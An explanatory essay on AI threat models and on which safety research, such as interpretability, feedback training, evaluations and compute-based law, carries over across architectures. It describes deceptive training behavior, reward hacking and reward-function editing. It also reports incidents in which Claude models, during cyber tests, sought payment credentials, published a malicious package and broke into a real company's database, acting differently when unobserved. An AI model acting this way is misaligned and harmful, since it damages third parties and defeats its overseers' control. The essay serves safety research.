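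Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who still accepts much of this picture, summarizes how such an AI was supposed to arrive in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). In this scenario, a small team builds it on modest hardware, and within days, weeks or maybe months it goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability, before the world has done anything to prepare.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a different danger in 2019, a trained network that acquires a goal its developers did not intend. Training rewards behavior, and more than one goal can produce the same behavior. If the exit is green in every maze a network trains on, the network may learn to look for exits or for green things, and its developers can't tell which until they try a maze with a green wall. In the worst case, a network that can recognize training behaves well during it to avoid being changed, then pursues its own goal later.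 Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann applied this argument in 2022 to networks that learn from huge amounts of data and then from human feedback. A large company would release such an AI publicly, after it had passed the company's tests.

A person who wants to do harm can misuse a capable AI assistant even if the assistant has no harmful goals of its own, and such assistants already exist. In November 2025 Anthropic said it had stopped the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI, as Smith (2025) reported in Fortune. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas including surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. These are attempts that the company noticed, so they don't show how much misuse succeeds.

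| Threat model | Premise | Does it depend on how developers build the AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improving maximizer | A few insights, and not much compute, separate weak AI from superhuman AI | Yes |
| Self-improving maximizer | The AI improves itself faster than anyone can respond | Partly, since improvements may need new hardware or long training |
| Self-improving maximizer | It pursues the literal goal in its code | Yes |
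| Unintended goals | Training rewards behavior and leaves the underlying goal open | Partly, since it applies only to AI that learns |
| Unintended goals | The network plans toward a lasting goal of its own | Yes |
| Unintended goals | It can tell training from real use | Mostly no, if it is capable enough |
| Both of the above | Most goals give reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown | No, but the AI must plan far ahead |
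| Misuse | The AI can do much of the work of an attack | No |
| Misuse | It helps people who intend harm | Partly, since developers can train it to refuse |

Language models did the most to undermine the premises of the maximizer threat model. Nobody writes a language model's goals as a formula, and the models usually interpret requests sensibly. Large companies also built them on enormous computers, after years of visible progress.

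Bostrom expected a superintelligence to understand what its programmers had meant and to pursue the goal in its code anyway. But language models understand ordinary requests while they are still weak enough to correct, so developers can use that understanding in training. This doesn't guarantee that a model will act on what it understands.

Language models affected the other two threat models differently. As Hubinger and colleagues had assumed, they are trained networks whose goals nobody can read directly, but they start by imitating human writing, which may give them fairly human habits. They also made misuse a much broader problem, because one system can now help with fraud, hacking and propaganda.

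### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson began arguing on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether a single AI could suddenly become more powerful than everything around it, a scenario Yudkowsky called "FOOM". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, their 2013 book, collects the exchange and records that they debated again in person in June 2011.

About 15 years after it began, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* graded the predictions that later events had tested:

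| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Who looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, the hand-built database of common sense, a promising approach? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or a computer copy of a scanned human brain? | The copy, by a small margin | AI | Yudkowsky, so far |
| Will AI projects be able to share what they learn and invent? | Yes, as designs become more alike | Hardly | Hanson |
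| What matters more, clever algorithms or compute and content? | Compute and content | Algorithms | Hanson |

In the passages that the review quotes, neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky expected a large network to learn from ordinary text, though each was right about something important. Hanson wrote that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously, which describes what happened with neural networks well, but the project he found promising was Cyc. Yudkowsky saw that Cyc would fail, but he thought a mind about as smart as a person's could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996.

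The review concludes that Hanson probably did a little better. It acknowledges that parts of the debate were only skimmed, and it includes only predictions with strong evidence, so it leaves out the main question of whether an AI will FOOM.

Yudkowsky's mistaken forecasts about compute and sharing still matter because he used them to support his threat model. If a powerful AI fits on a desktop and its improvements are useless to other projects, one group can get far ahead unnoticed. This is much less likely if the AI needs a data center and rivals can copy its design. His argument that a capable AI would seek resources doesn't depend on either forecast, and neither forecaster's record is evidence for or against it.

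### Do the old arguments survive?

Some researchers think many people kept the conclusions of older threat models after the picture of AI behind those models had failed. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward in reinforcement learning is a signal that adjusts a network's parameters, and that the resulting network need not have reward as its goal. Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that people form values by processes not very different from deep learning, so there is less reason to expect a trained network's values to be alien. On their view, someone who expected disaster because AI would be a maximizer should now expect it less, or give a new reason.

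Defenders reply that the main argument was always about the competent pursuit of goals, however a system works. Byrnes makes this case in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence:

1. Suppose an AI founds innovative companies and runs them for years. It can't do that by acting at random, so something must explain how it finds actions that work.
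2. Only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI imitates skilled people, or it has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfill them.
3. Imitation brings human scruples with it, but can't take an AI far beyond what people have already done.
4. Superintelligence must therefore come from the search for effective actions, whether developers add it to language models or invent something else.
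5. An AI that searches in this way will be ruthless unless its designers prevent it, and nobody yet knows how.

The argument doesn't specify an architecture, so a new architecture can't refute it directly. But its third and fifth steps are claims about what particular methods can do. A commenter on the essay objected that people invented writing, so a perfect imitation of people should be able to invent such things too. The commenter also suggested that an AI built on human imitation might keep human-like goals even as it got better at achieving results.

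Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed virtual world. To make lasting progress, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. He thinks this could work only if it selected for results, and that after enough time such selection would dilute whatever the models had learned from people. He may be right about thousands of years, but his argument applies less to the next few years, when human text will still have shaped much of what the models do.

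He also thinks imitation explains nearly all of what language models can do today. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he illustrates this with partly invented numbers for a model's chance of producing a hard mathematical proof. The probability is 10⁻⁵⁰ for an untrained network, 0.1% after it learns to predict text, 1% after training on human feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Measured in factors of ten, text prediction supplies 47 of about 49.5, or 95% of the improvement. But a mathematician who wants the proof will care more about the rise from 0.1% to 30%.

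The dispute is therefore about how likely each method is to produce an AI that plans competently toward goals people would reject. Turner and Pope are right that the failure of the maximizer picture removes one reason to expect such an AI. The defenders are also right that it would be dangerous whatever its architecture, but we can't infer from this how likely one is.

### Models that attacked real systems

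In 2026 Anthropic found four incidents in which versions of Claude broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to find a secret piece of information on a fictional target. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The models ran without the cyber safeguards used on the public versions.

Anthropic changed its explanation within two months. It first reported three of the incidents on July 30, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and treated them as closer to operational failures because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue.

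Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst. It needed an email address to register with PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. It tried to use credentials for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, then found a free disposable email service. It published three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a real security company's database.

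The researchers then reran the model from points partway through the task, with edited evidence. When the evidence made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs one at a time without the task history, were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system.

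Two other models behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. With added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, it went ahead much less often.
- An internal research model stopped when it realized that the internet was real. In most reruns it carried on, so this may have been luck.

These incidents resemble the maximizer threat model in that the models pursued an assigned task at other people's expense. But none of them improved itself or tried to gain resources beyond what the task needed. Anthropic also found no goals beyond the task, no coordination between models and no attempt to evade oversight, which counts against a hidden goal of the kind Hubinger and colleagues feared. That evidence isn't conclusive, because in later questioning Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm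 when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

Anthropic was investigating its own products, and METR had only just agreed to investigate independently. The incidents also seem rare. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious, though most of those models had no chance to attack anything real. Such behavior can also occur without misconfiguration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions after the testers deliberately gave it internet access.

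Byrnes predicted in 2025 that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks would make language models more ruthless, because it rewards success by any means. The assessment only partly supports him. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found biased reasoning during reinforcement learning, but it did not become more common as training went on, and adding exercises in good conduct reduced it. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% rate may not carry over to real systems.

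### Will the dangerous AI be a language model?

Byrnes expects the most dangerous AI to be built very differently from a language model. He thinks there is a fairly simple learning method that nobody has discovered, and that the human brain proves it exists. The brain's design has to be simple enough to fit in a small genome, and people have used essentially the same design to invent farming, science and rockets. He calls an AI that uses the same method "brain-like", even if it doesn't copy the brain's wiring or have human desires.

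He makes several unusually specific guesses about it:

- Training it to human level would take about one gaming graphics card.
- Going from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years of research.
- That step would take two years at most, and possibly almost no time, so the AI might never reach the market before becoming superintelligent.

This brings back much of the maximizer threat model, including the small team, but without needing the AI to improve itself. It also brings back the concern that an AI would pursue its goals literally. A language model copies what people do, while a brain-like AI would only learn facts from watching them. In Byrnes's example, someone who sees a man waiting for ice cream learns where to get it, but joins the line only if they already want some. A brain-like AI would get its wants from a reward function written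 in code, and reward functions have loopholes. For example, one program paused Tetris forever to avoid losing.

He expects further trouble even if the reward function is good. Such an AI would judge its plans by a learned estimate of future reward, which may be wrong about plans the AI has never tried. A bad result would normally correct the estimate, but not if the plan was to edit the reward function itself.

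Byrnes uses the Riemann hypothesis to answer people who think a simple method would have been found by now. When he wrote in 2025, nobody had proved it despite a million-dollar prize, and he thought the proof might still turn out to be elegant. The comparison is weaker now because the proof that Levent Alpöge and Claude found in November 2026, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified, is enormous, though an elegant one may yet appear. More importantly, Byrnes had written that language models would remain productivity aids, like code editors and search engines, and would not become autonomous researchers. Claude's part in the proof makes it more likely that language models will help find any new method. Byrnes had said he wasn't sure this would matter to him, since his concern is what happens after the method is found.

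Byrnes's estimate of compute is also hard to accept. In chess, Go, photographs and language, the winning methods used more compute than the programs they replaced. He answers that a different algorithm could have a completely different relationship between compute and performance, as the brain's does. But estimates of the brain's computing power differ by many orders of magnitude, so the brain is weak evidence that one graphics card would be enough.

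He has also said that language models will never found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help, whatever training and tools developers add. This claim is testable because a single success would refute it.

Scott Alexander thinks even those who expect a new method shouldn't count on a long wait. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted T years will probably last about as long again. In its usual form, the chance of waiting more than t further years is

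T / (T + t)

The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, was nine years old when he wrote. The formula gives a 50% chance of an equally important advance within nine more years. It gives a 25% chance within three, because the chance of no such advance in that time is 9 / (9 + 3), or 75%. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, it gives a 25% chance within about five years.

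These numbers depend heavily on which advances count. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes written-out reasoning, from 2024, and counting it would give a 50% chance of another advance of that size within two years. A new advance also might not be enough for general AI. Still, his argument shows that "language models won't get there" is a poor reason to assume decades of safety. Unlike Byrnes, he expects progress under a new method to continue from wherever language models stop, at about the same rate, which would leave people more time to notice a problem.

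### Adding up the risk

Nobody has to choose one of these methods in order to estimate the risk. The total is

total risk = sum over methods of P(method) × P(harm | method)

P(method) is the probability that a method produces the first AI of some stated ability, and P(harm | method) is the probability of serious harm if it does. The methods must not overlap and must together cover every possibility. Each P(harm | method) should include every relevant threat model, so the figure for language models has to include both misuse and unintended goals.

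Suppose a planner who considered brain-like AI impossible now gives it a 10% chance (an invented figure) and reduces the other probabilities in proportion.

| Method | Chance of harm if it wins | Chance it wins, before | Risk, before | Chance it wins, after | Risk, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models with further training and tools | 5% | 80% | 4.0% | 72% | 3.6% |
| Brain-like AI | 50% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 5.0% |
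| Anything else | 10% | 20% | 2.0% | 18% | 1.8% |
| **Total** | | **100%** | **6.0%** | **100%** | **10.4%** |

The total rises by almost three-quarters, and nearly half of it now comes from a method that will probably not win. If the new method gets probability p and has a chance of harm h, the change in the total is

p × (h − old total)

Here the total rises by 0.10 × (0.50 − 0.06), or 4.4 percentage points. Whether it rises or falls depends on h. If brain-like AI had only a 2% chance of causing harm, taking it seriously would lower the total from 6% to 5.6%.

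The history of dismissed methods can't supply a success rate for brain-like AI, so a planner should try several values besides 10%. A 1% chance gives a total risk of 6.4%, and a 20% chance gives 14.8%. The chance that such an AI would cause harm matters just as much. Byrnes considers disaster close to certain if it arrives without new safety techniques. If the chance of brain-like AI stays at 10%, a 95% chance of harm raises the total risk to 14.9%, and a 15% chance lowers it to 6.9%.

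This reasoning is open to abuse, since anyone can raise the total estimated risk by imagining a method that is sure to be catastrophic. One safeguard is that the methods' probabilities must add up to 100%, so any probability given to a new method must be taken from the others. The chance that a method causes harm also needs its own evidence. For brain-like AI, that evidence is mostly theoretical, though some comes from much weaker programs that exploited loopholes in their rewards.

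If everyone thinks a method has no chance of working, nobody prepares for it, which makes harm more likely if it does work.

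## Which safety work depends on an assumed architecture?

Most AI safety research now studies language models, nearly all of which are transformers. If the first really dangerous AI has a different design, only some of this work will still apply. Researchers have partly tested what carries over by trying tools built for transformers on other networks.

### Looking inside the network

Interpretability research tries to work out what a network is computing from its internal numbers. As a transformer processes text, it keeps a long list of numbers for each word, and every layer adds something to the list. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that breaks these lists into parts people may be able to recognize:

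1. Researchers record the lists at one layer while the model reads a large amount of text.
2. They train the autoencoder to rebuild each list by adding up a few entries from a big dictionary, which it learns at the same time. Training penalizes errors and, in many versions, the use of too many entries.
3. They look at the passages where an entry is active and give it a label, such as "French text".
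4. They strengthen or remove that entry while the model runs, and see whether its output changes as the label predicts.

This recipe requires a network with such lists. The network need not be a transformer, but researchers have worked out most of the details on transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that even variations on the transformer complicate this work. In many current models, a router sends each word to a few of several hundred small networks called experts. If a researcher changes a number in one layer, later layers may choose different experts, which makes it hard to tell what the original change did.

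The best-studied alternatives to transformers are recurrent models such as Mamba and RWKV. A transformer can look back at every earlier word, while a recurrent model compresses all earlier text into a fixed-size memory. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tested three interpretability tools designed for transformers on these recurrent models, and all three largely worked.

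Steering takes the average difference between a model's internal numbers when it shows a behavior and when it doesn't, then adds that difference while the model runs. It changed the probability of a behavior by at most 0.15 in Mamba, compared with 0.20 in a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. Another tool, which reads the model's provisional guess at the next word from its middle layers, also worked much as it does in transformers.

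The third experiment is closest to a safety problem. The researchers trained models to answer wrongly whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. They then used only easy questions without Bob to train simple probes to read the right answer from the models' internal numbers. On hard questions with Bob, one kind of probe scored 0.78 for Mamba and 0.75 for the transformer, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector for unusual internal activity did slightly worse on Mamba (0.82) than on the transformer (0.85).

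These tools don't show how a network reaches its answer. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, went further by comparing the dictionaries that sparse autoencoders find in a small Mamba model and a small transformer. For each entry in the transformer's dictionary, they looked for the Mamba entry whose activity correlated most closely with it over a million words or word fragments. The best matches had an average correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two transformers of the same design trained from different random starting points. Changing the architecture therefore added little to the variation already found between training runs. When the researchers compared individual neurons instead of dictionary entries, they found almost no similarity.

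They also traced how each network continues a repeated sequence and found similar mechanisms, with one odd difference. Mamba often stores information about a word only when it reaches the next word, so someone who expected it to work like a transformer would look for that information in the wrong place.

The closest matches were mostly simple entries, such as ones that respond to a single word or punctuation mark. Entries for more complicated ideas matched less well, which matters for safety because an entry for something like deception would presumably be complicated.

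A more recent comparison reports much stronger agreement but is weaker evidence. Nagaraj, Joshi and Kunder (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, found that 99.98% of a Mamba model's entries were "aligned" with a transformer's. They scored each pair of entries by dividing the number of places in the text where both were active by the number where at least one was. They counted any score above 0.35 as aligned, a threshold they chose after seeing the results, and the best pair scored only 0.41. They also didn't measure how much unrelated entries overlap.

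#### When the tool has to change

Sparse autoencoders have a more basic problem with newer recurrent models, whose memory is a grid of numbers instead of a list. For each word, some of these models add to the memory a grid made by multiplying two lists. The lists (1, 2) and (3, 4), for example, would give a grid with the rows (3, 4) and (6, 8). *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) studies a model whose grid has 16,384 numbers, but the two lists behind each update have only 256 in total. An ordinary autoencoder would learn grids with 16,384 free numbers. Most such grids aren't the product of any two lists, so they can't stand in for one of the model's own updates.

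Young built an autoencoder whose entries are always products of two lists. To test it, he replaced one of the model's updates with a learned entry and checked whether the final word probabilities were closer to the original than when he deleted the update. They were closer in 92.4% of 4,851 cases, and in 88.1% on a version of Mamba with a different kind of update. But when he tried the same method on a model about five times as large, replacement did no better than chance. Fewer than 1% of the entries reappeared when he retrained the autoencoder from another random start.

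Diffusion language models needed a smaller change. They start with partly or wholly blank text and fill it in over many steps, instead of writing from left to right. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had to choose whether to train their autoencoders on the blank positions or the filled ones, and they had to repeat any steering at every step. They scored steering by how strongly the intended idea appeared and how fluent the text remained. In the deepest layer they tested, the diffusion model Dream scored up to 0.38 and a comparable ordinary model scored −0.02. In one of the middle layers, the ordinary model did slightly better, 0.14 to 0.11. Dream is still a transformer, so this mostly tests the autoencoders on a new way of producing text.

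All these networks learned by predicting text, and the largest had about 27 billion parameters. The experiments are decent evidence that interpretability methods would still work, with some rebuilding, if another kind of text predictor replaced transformers. They provide almost no evidence about systems that learn in some other way, such as the "brain-like" AI that Steven Byrnes expects.

A change of architecture might also set safety work back less than it seems, because sparse autoencoders are not yet very useful for some jobs on transformers. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies and found mixed results. In one test of making a model answer in a chosen language, steering with its raw internal numbers scored 84.5, compared with 42.3 for steering with autoencoder entries. The two methods used different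 layers, which may explain part of the gap.

### Training from feedback

Training from human feedback, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, depends on a second network that learns to score outputs as people would. If it gives outputs A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

With a difference of 2 points, this is about 88%.

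The formula works for any system whose outputs people can compare, and the method predates the language models now associated with it. In 2017 Paul Christiano and researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used about 900 human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The robot's network did not process language, so applying the method to language models a few years later was a successful transfer to a very different system.

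The method might need more feedback to work on systems other than language models. A language model has already read a huge number of good and bad answers, so a small amount of feedback is enough to bring out the good ones. A system without that background would have to rely much more on the comparisons to learn what people want. It might also get high scores from the scoring network without learning what the people who made the comparisons cared about.

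Anthropic's constitutional AI, first described in 2022, depends more on language than training on human comparisons does. A language model judges answers against a list of written principles, replacing many of the human comparisons. If a new kind of AI couldn't read, a language model might still be able to judge its behavior, provided somebody could describe that behavior in words. Both methods also assume that developers can change the system by training it. Developers of a hand-written system like Cyc would have to edit its rules instead.

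### Testing behavior

Behavioral tests assume the least about architecture, because a tester only has to give the system a task and see what it does. A chess match could compare Deep Blue with AlphaZero, although the two had little in common internally. A test of whether an AI can break into a computer network can also compare systems with different architectures.

The testing procedure is less portable than the tasks. Testers have learned how to get the best performance out of language models, for example by letting them write out their reasoning or use tools. They wouldn't know the equivalent tricks for a new design, so their first results might badly underestimate it. (Checking a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble works only while models reason in legible text.)

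Current safety tests also rely on the system staying roughly the same afterward. Today's models mostly do, but if Rich Sutton is right that future systems will learn continually from experience, a system could pass a test in March and have quite different abilities by June. Testers would need to repeat the tests, and a certificate issued before release would be much weaker evidence of safety.

Even when a system doesn't change, good behavior in a test doesn't prove that it will behave well elsewhere. This is the main reason to want interpretability as well as testing, although Barez and colleagues conclude that neither is sufficient by itself.

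### Mathematics about ideal agents

Some researchers have tried to avoid guessing the architecture by studying an idealized agent that has a goal and chooses whatever action best achieves it. Much of this work took place at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

MIRI's talk *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* illustrates the approach with the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broom's goal is worth 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. Once the cauldron looks full, the broom might be 99% sure it has succeeded. Pouring in more water could raise that to 99.9%, which adds 0.009 to the goal's expected value. The broom therefore keeps pouring even if the workshop floods, because its goal doesn't include the workshop.

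The conclusion follows whether the broom runs on a neural network or on hand-written rules, as long as it maximizes expected value. The weak point of the argument is the assumption that it does. Minsky and Papert's theorem about perceptrons is still true, but it applies to few of the networks people later built. Similarly, a theorem about perfect maximizers can be correct but of little use for understanding a language model, which has no goal written into it and may not pursue any goal consistently.

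An approach between the two is to describe ways a system can go wrong without specifying the system in much detail. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) listed five practical problems and sorted them by cause. Two of them, harmful side effects and exploiting loopholes in the reward, come from giving a system the wrong objective. The standard example of a side effect was a cleaning robot knocking over a vase as it crossed a room. Ten years later, Claude models broke into real companies' systems while trying to complete a test, which is recognizably the same problem in a very different machine. The description of the problem still applies, but the solutions people proposed in 2016, such as penalizing a robot for changing its surroundings, need a good deal of adaptation.

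### Legal thresholds based on compute

Lawmakers have to decide which AI systems deserve special attention before anyone knows what those systems can do. Both the European Union and California use the amount of training computation as a criterion, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations |
| What counts | Cumulative training compute | Original training plus later fine-tuning and similar changes |
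| Who has the heaviest duties | Providers of models above the threshold | Developers above the threshold with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Main duties | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect against theft and attack | Publish a safety framework, report on new models, report serious incidents |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |
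| Dates | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | In force from January 2026 |

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, gives four reasons for basing thresholds on compute. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. Developers can estimate the amount before training starts. Outsiders, such as the companies that rent out computers, can check it without seeing trade secrets. And because compute is expensive, a threshold doesn't affect small developers. According to the European Commission, training a model at the EU threshold costs tens of millions of euros.

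The thresholds were based on the models of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the EU threshold. California's threshold matches the one in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. No known model had reached that threshold when Biden signed the order.

For an ordinary transformer, a rough formula gives the compute:

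training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × word fragments in the training text

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion word fragments, so training it took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3% of the EU threshold. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion fragments would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which exceeds the threshold. These estimates depend on the architecture. For the routed models described earlier, one has to count only the experts that each word uses. Regulators can avoid this problem by counting chips instead. If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they reach 10²⁵ in 29 days, regardless of the architecture they are training.

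#### Why the thresholds are weakening

Neither threshold counts the computation a model uses after training. A model that fell just short of 10²⁵ FLOP might become much more capable if its users let it reason for hours, or try a problem a thousand times and keep the best answer. Erben and colleagues warn that such techniques have weakened the link between training compute and ability. They add that developers may use one model to write training material for another, and it isn't obvious whose total should include that compute. They also note that in self-play, as in AlphaZero, the system spends much of its computation playing games to learn from, so training looks a lot like ordinary use. They propose counting by default all computation that directly contributes to changing the released model's parameters, with specified exceptions.

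Training a model to a given level of ability also takes less compute over time. If better algorithms halve the compute needed every year, a model that needed 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would need 5 × 10²⁴ in 2026, half the EU threshold. Meanwhile, developers have more and faster chips, so many unremarkable models exceed the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts expected tens of models to pass it within months.

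The threshold can therefore be too low for one purpose and too high for another. Raising it would single out the most advanced models again, and Erben and colleagues recommend aiming for the top 10 or 20. But a higher threshold would also exempt models more capable than those that worried lawmakers in 2023. Lowering it would catch such models along with many harmless ones.

A very different architecture could make the compute thresholds irrelevant. Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a brain-like AI to human level. A fast card performs roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about 3 × 10²¹ in a year. That is around one three-thousandth of the EU threshold and one thirty-thousandth of California's. If he is wrong and the next method needs as much compute as today's, the thresholds, which don't depend on how the network works, would carry over better than most interpretability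 tools.

#### The law in late 2026

The EU has kept its threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed that year for a higher one to ease the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported revising the threshold and giving companies a way to contest the classification. The Commission can change the number without a new act of parliament, but as of April 2026 it had not committed to doing so.

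An amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the separate rules for high-risk uses of AI by 12 to 16 months, but *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that it rolled back nothing already in force. Six days later, the Commission gained the power to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, as Stan (2026) describes in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. Companies must also tell the Commission within two weeks of expecting a model to cross the threshold, which can happen while they are still planning the training, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act can cover models that a company never releases.

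In the EU, the Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, using criteria such as its abilities and number of users. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes a way to measure how widely a model is used, because a widely used model can do harm through small biases even if it isn't especially capable. The EU criteria would still work for a new architecture, but regulators can't apply most of them until the model exists. California's law has no alternative to its compute threshold, but it requires a state agency to recommend updates to its definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

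### How much to bet on the current architecture

In November 2016, when language models were still minor tools, Christiano argued that safety researchers should concentrate on "prosaic" AI, which would be built from existing methods and reach human level without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He put the chance of this above 10%, and his argument didn't depend on it being the most likely outcome.

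He argued that researchers could write down roughly what a prosaic system would look like and check their proposals against it, which they couldn't do for a system nobody had invented. He also thought that if AI arrived soon, it would probably be prosaic, because there would be little time for new ideas. Early safety work matters most in that case, since few other people will have done any. Even if AI turned out not to be prosaic, he expected it to share important features with existing methods, so the work wouldn't be wasted.

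He also gave an upper bound on how much researchers lose by not knowing the details of the future system. Suppose the likeliest of several designs has a 40% chance of being the right one. Someone who works on it has a 40% chance of having chosen correctly. Knowing the answer in advance would raise that to 100%, making the work at most 2.5 times as valuable on average. But a researcher who picks the wrong design may achieve nothing, which is a reason for the field as a whole to spread its efforts.

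Some people at MIRI thought prosaic AI would be practically impossible to make safe, and that the only hope was to understand intelligence much better first. Christiano replied that claims of impossibility are very hard to establish, and that if this one were true, a clear demonstration would help persuade developers to change course. But *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* describes a project MIRI itself started in 2016 on the assumption that advanced AI might resemble current machine learning. The project's research agenda (Taylor et al., 2016) required any solution to work on far more capable systems too, and ruled out those that relied on the AI failing to discover some fact or strategy.

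Christiano's bet has done well so far, since today's AI systems are prosaic in his sense. But he expected such systems to learn mainly by reinforcement learning, and language models instead got most of their knowledge from predicting text. Training from human feedback was still useful.

The best argument for safety work that applies across architectures is that experts have confidently bet on one method and been wrong. Safety measures designed for expert systems in the 1980s would have been of little use by 2020. But without a real system to test general work on, researchers can't easily tell whether it is any good.

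#### An illustrative split

A simple model shows how the two kinds of work might share a budget. Let x be the share that goes to work on the current architecture and p the chance that this architecture lasts. If it lasts, that work is worth a·√x, and otherwise nothing. General work is worth b·√(1−x) either way. The square roots represent diminishing returns, since four times the effort gives only twice the result. The expected value is

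p·a·√x + b·√(1−x)

The best split is where moving a little more money in either direction gains nothing, which gives

x = (p·a)² / ((p·a)² + b²)

Suppose work on the current architecture is twice as productive when it applies, so a = 2 and b = 1.

| Chance the architecture lasts | Best share for specific work | Value at the best split | Value if all the money goes to specific work | Value if it all goes to general work |
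|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.66 | 1.72 | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 0.39 | 1.28 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With these numbers, more than a third of the money should go to work on the current architecture even if it will probably be replaced, and a third should go to general work even if that architecture will probably last. The exact share matters little. Someone who put 66% into architecture-specific work, believing the architecture had a 70% chance of lasting when the chance was really 40%, would lose only about 4% of the achievable value. Putting everything into specific work would lose 38%.

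The model is too harsh on specific work in one respect, because it assumes that all of it becomes worthless if the architecture changes. If a fraction t carries over, p becomes

p + (1 − p)·t

With a 40% chance that the architecture lasts and half the work carrying over, this is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, and the best share goes back up to 0.66. Learning that half the work transfers would therefore change the budget as much as learning that the architecture is 30 percentage points more likely to last. Researchers can't run an experiment to find out which architecture will win, but they can already test transfer by trying today's tools on Mamba or a diffusion model.
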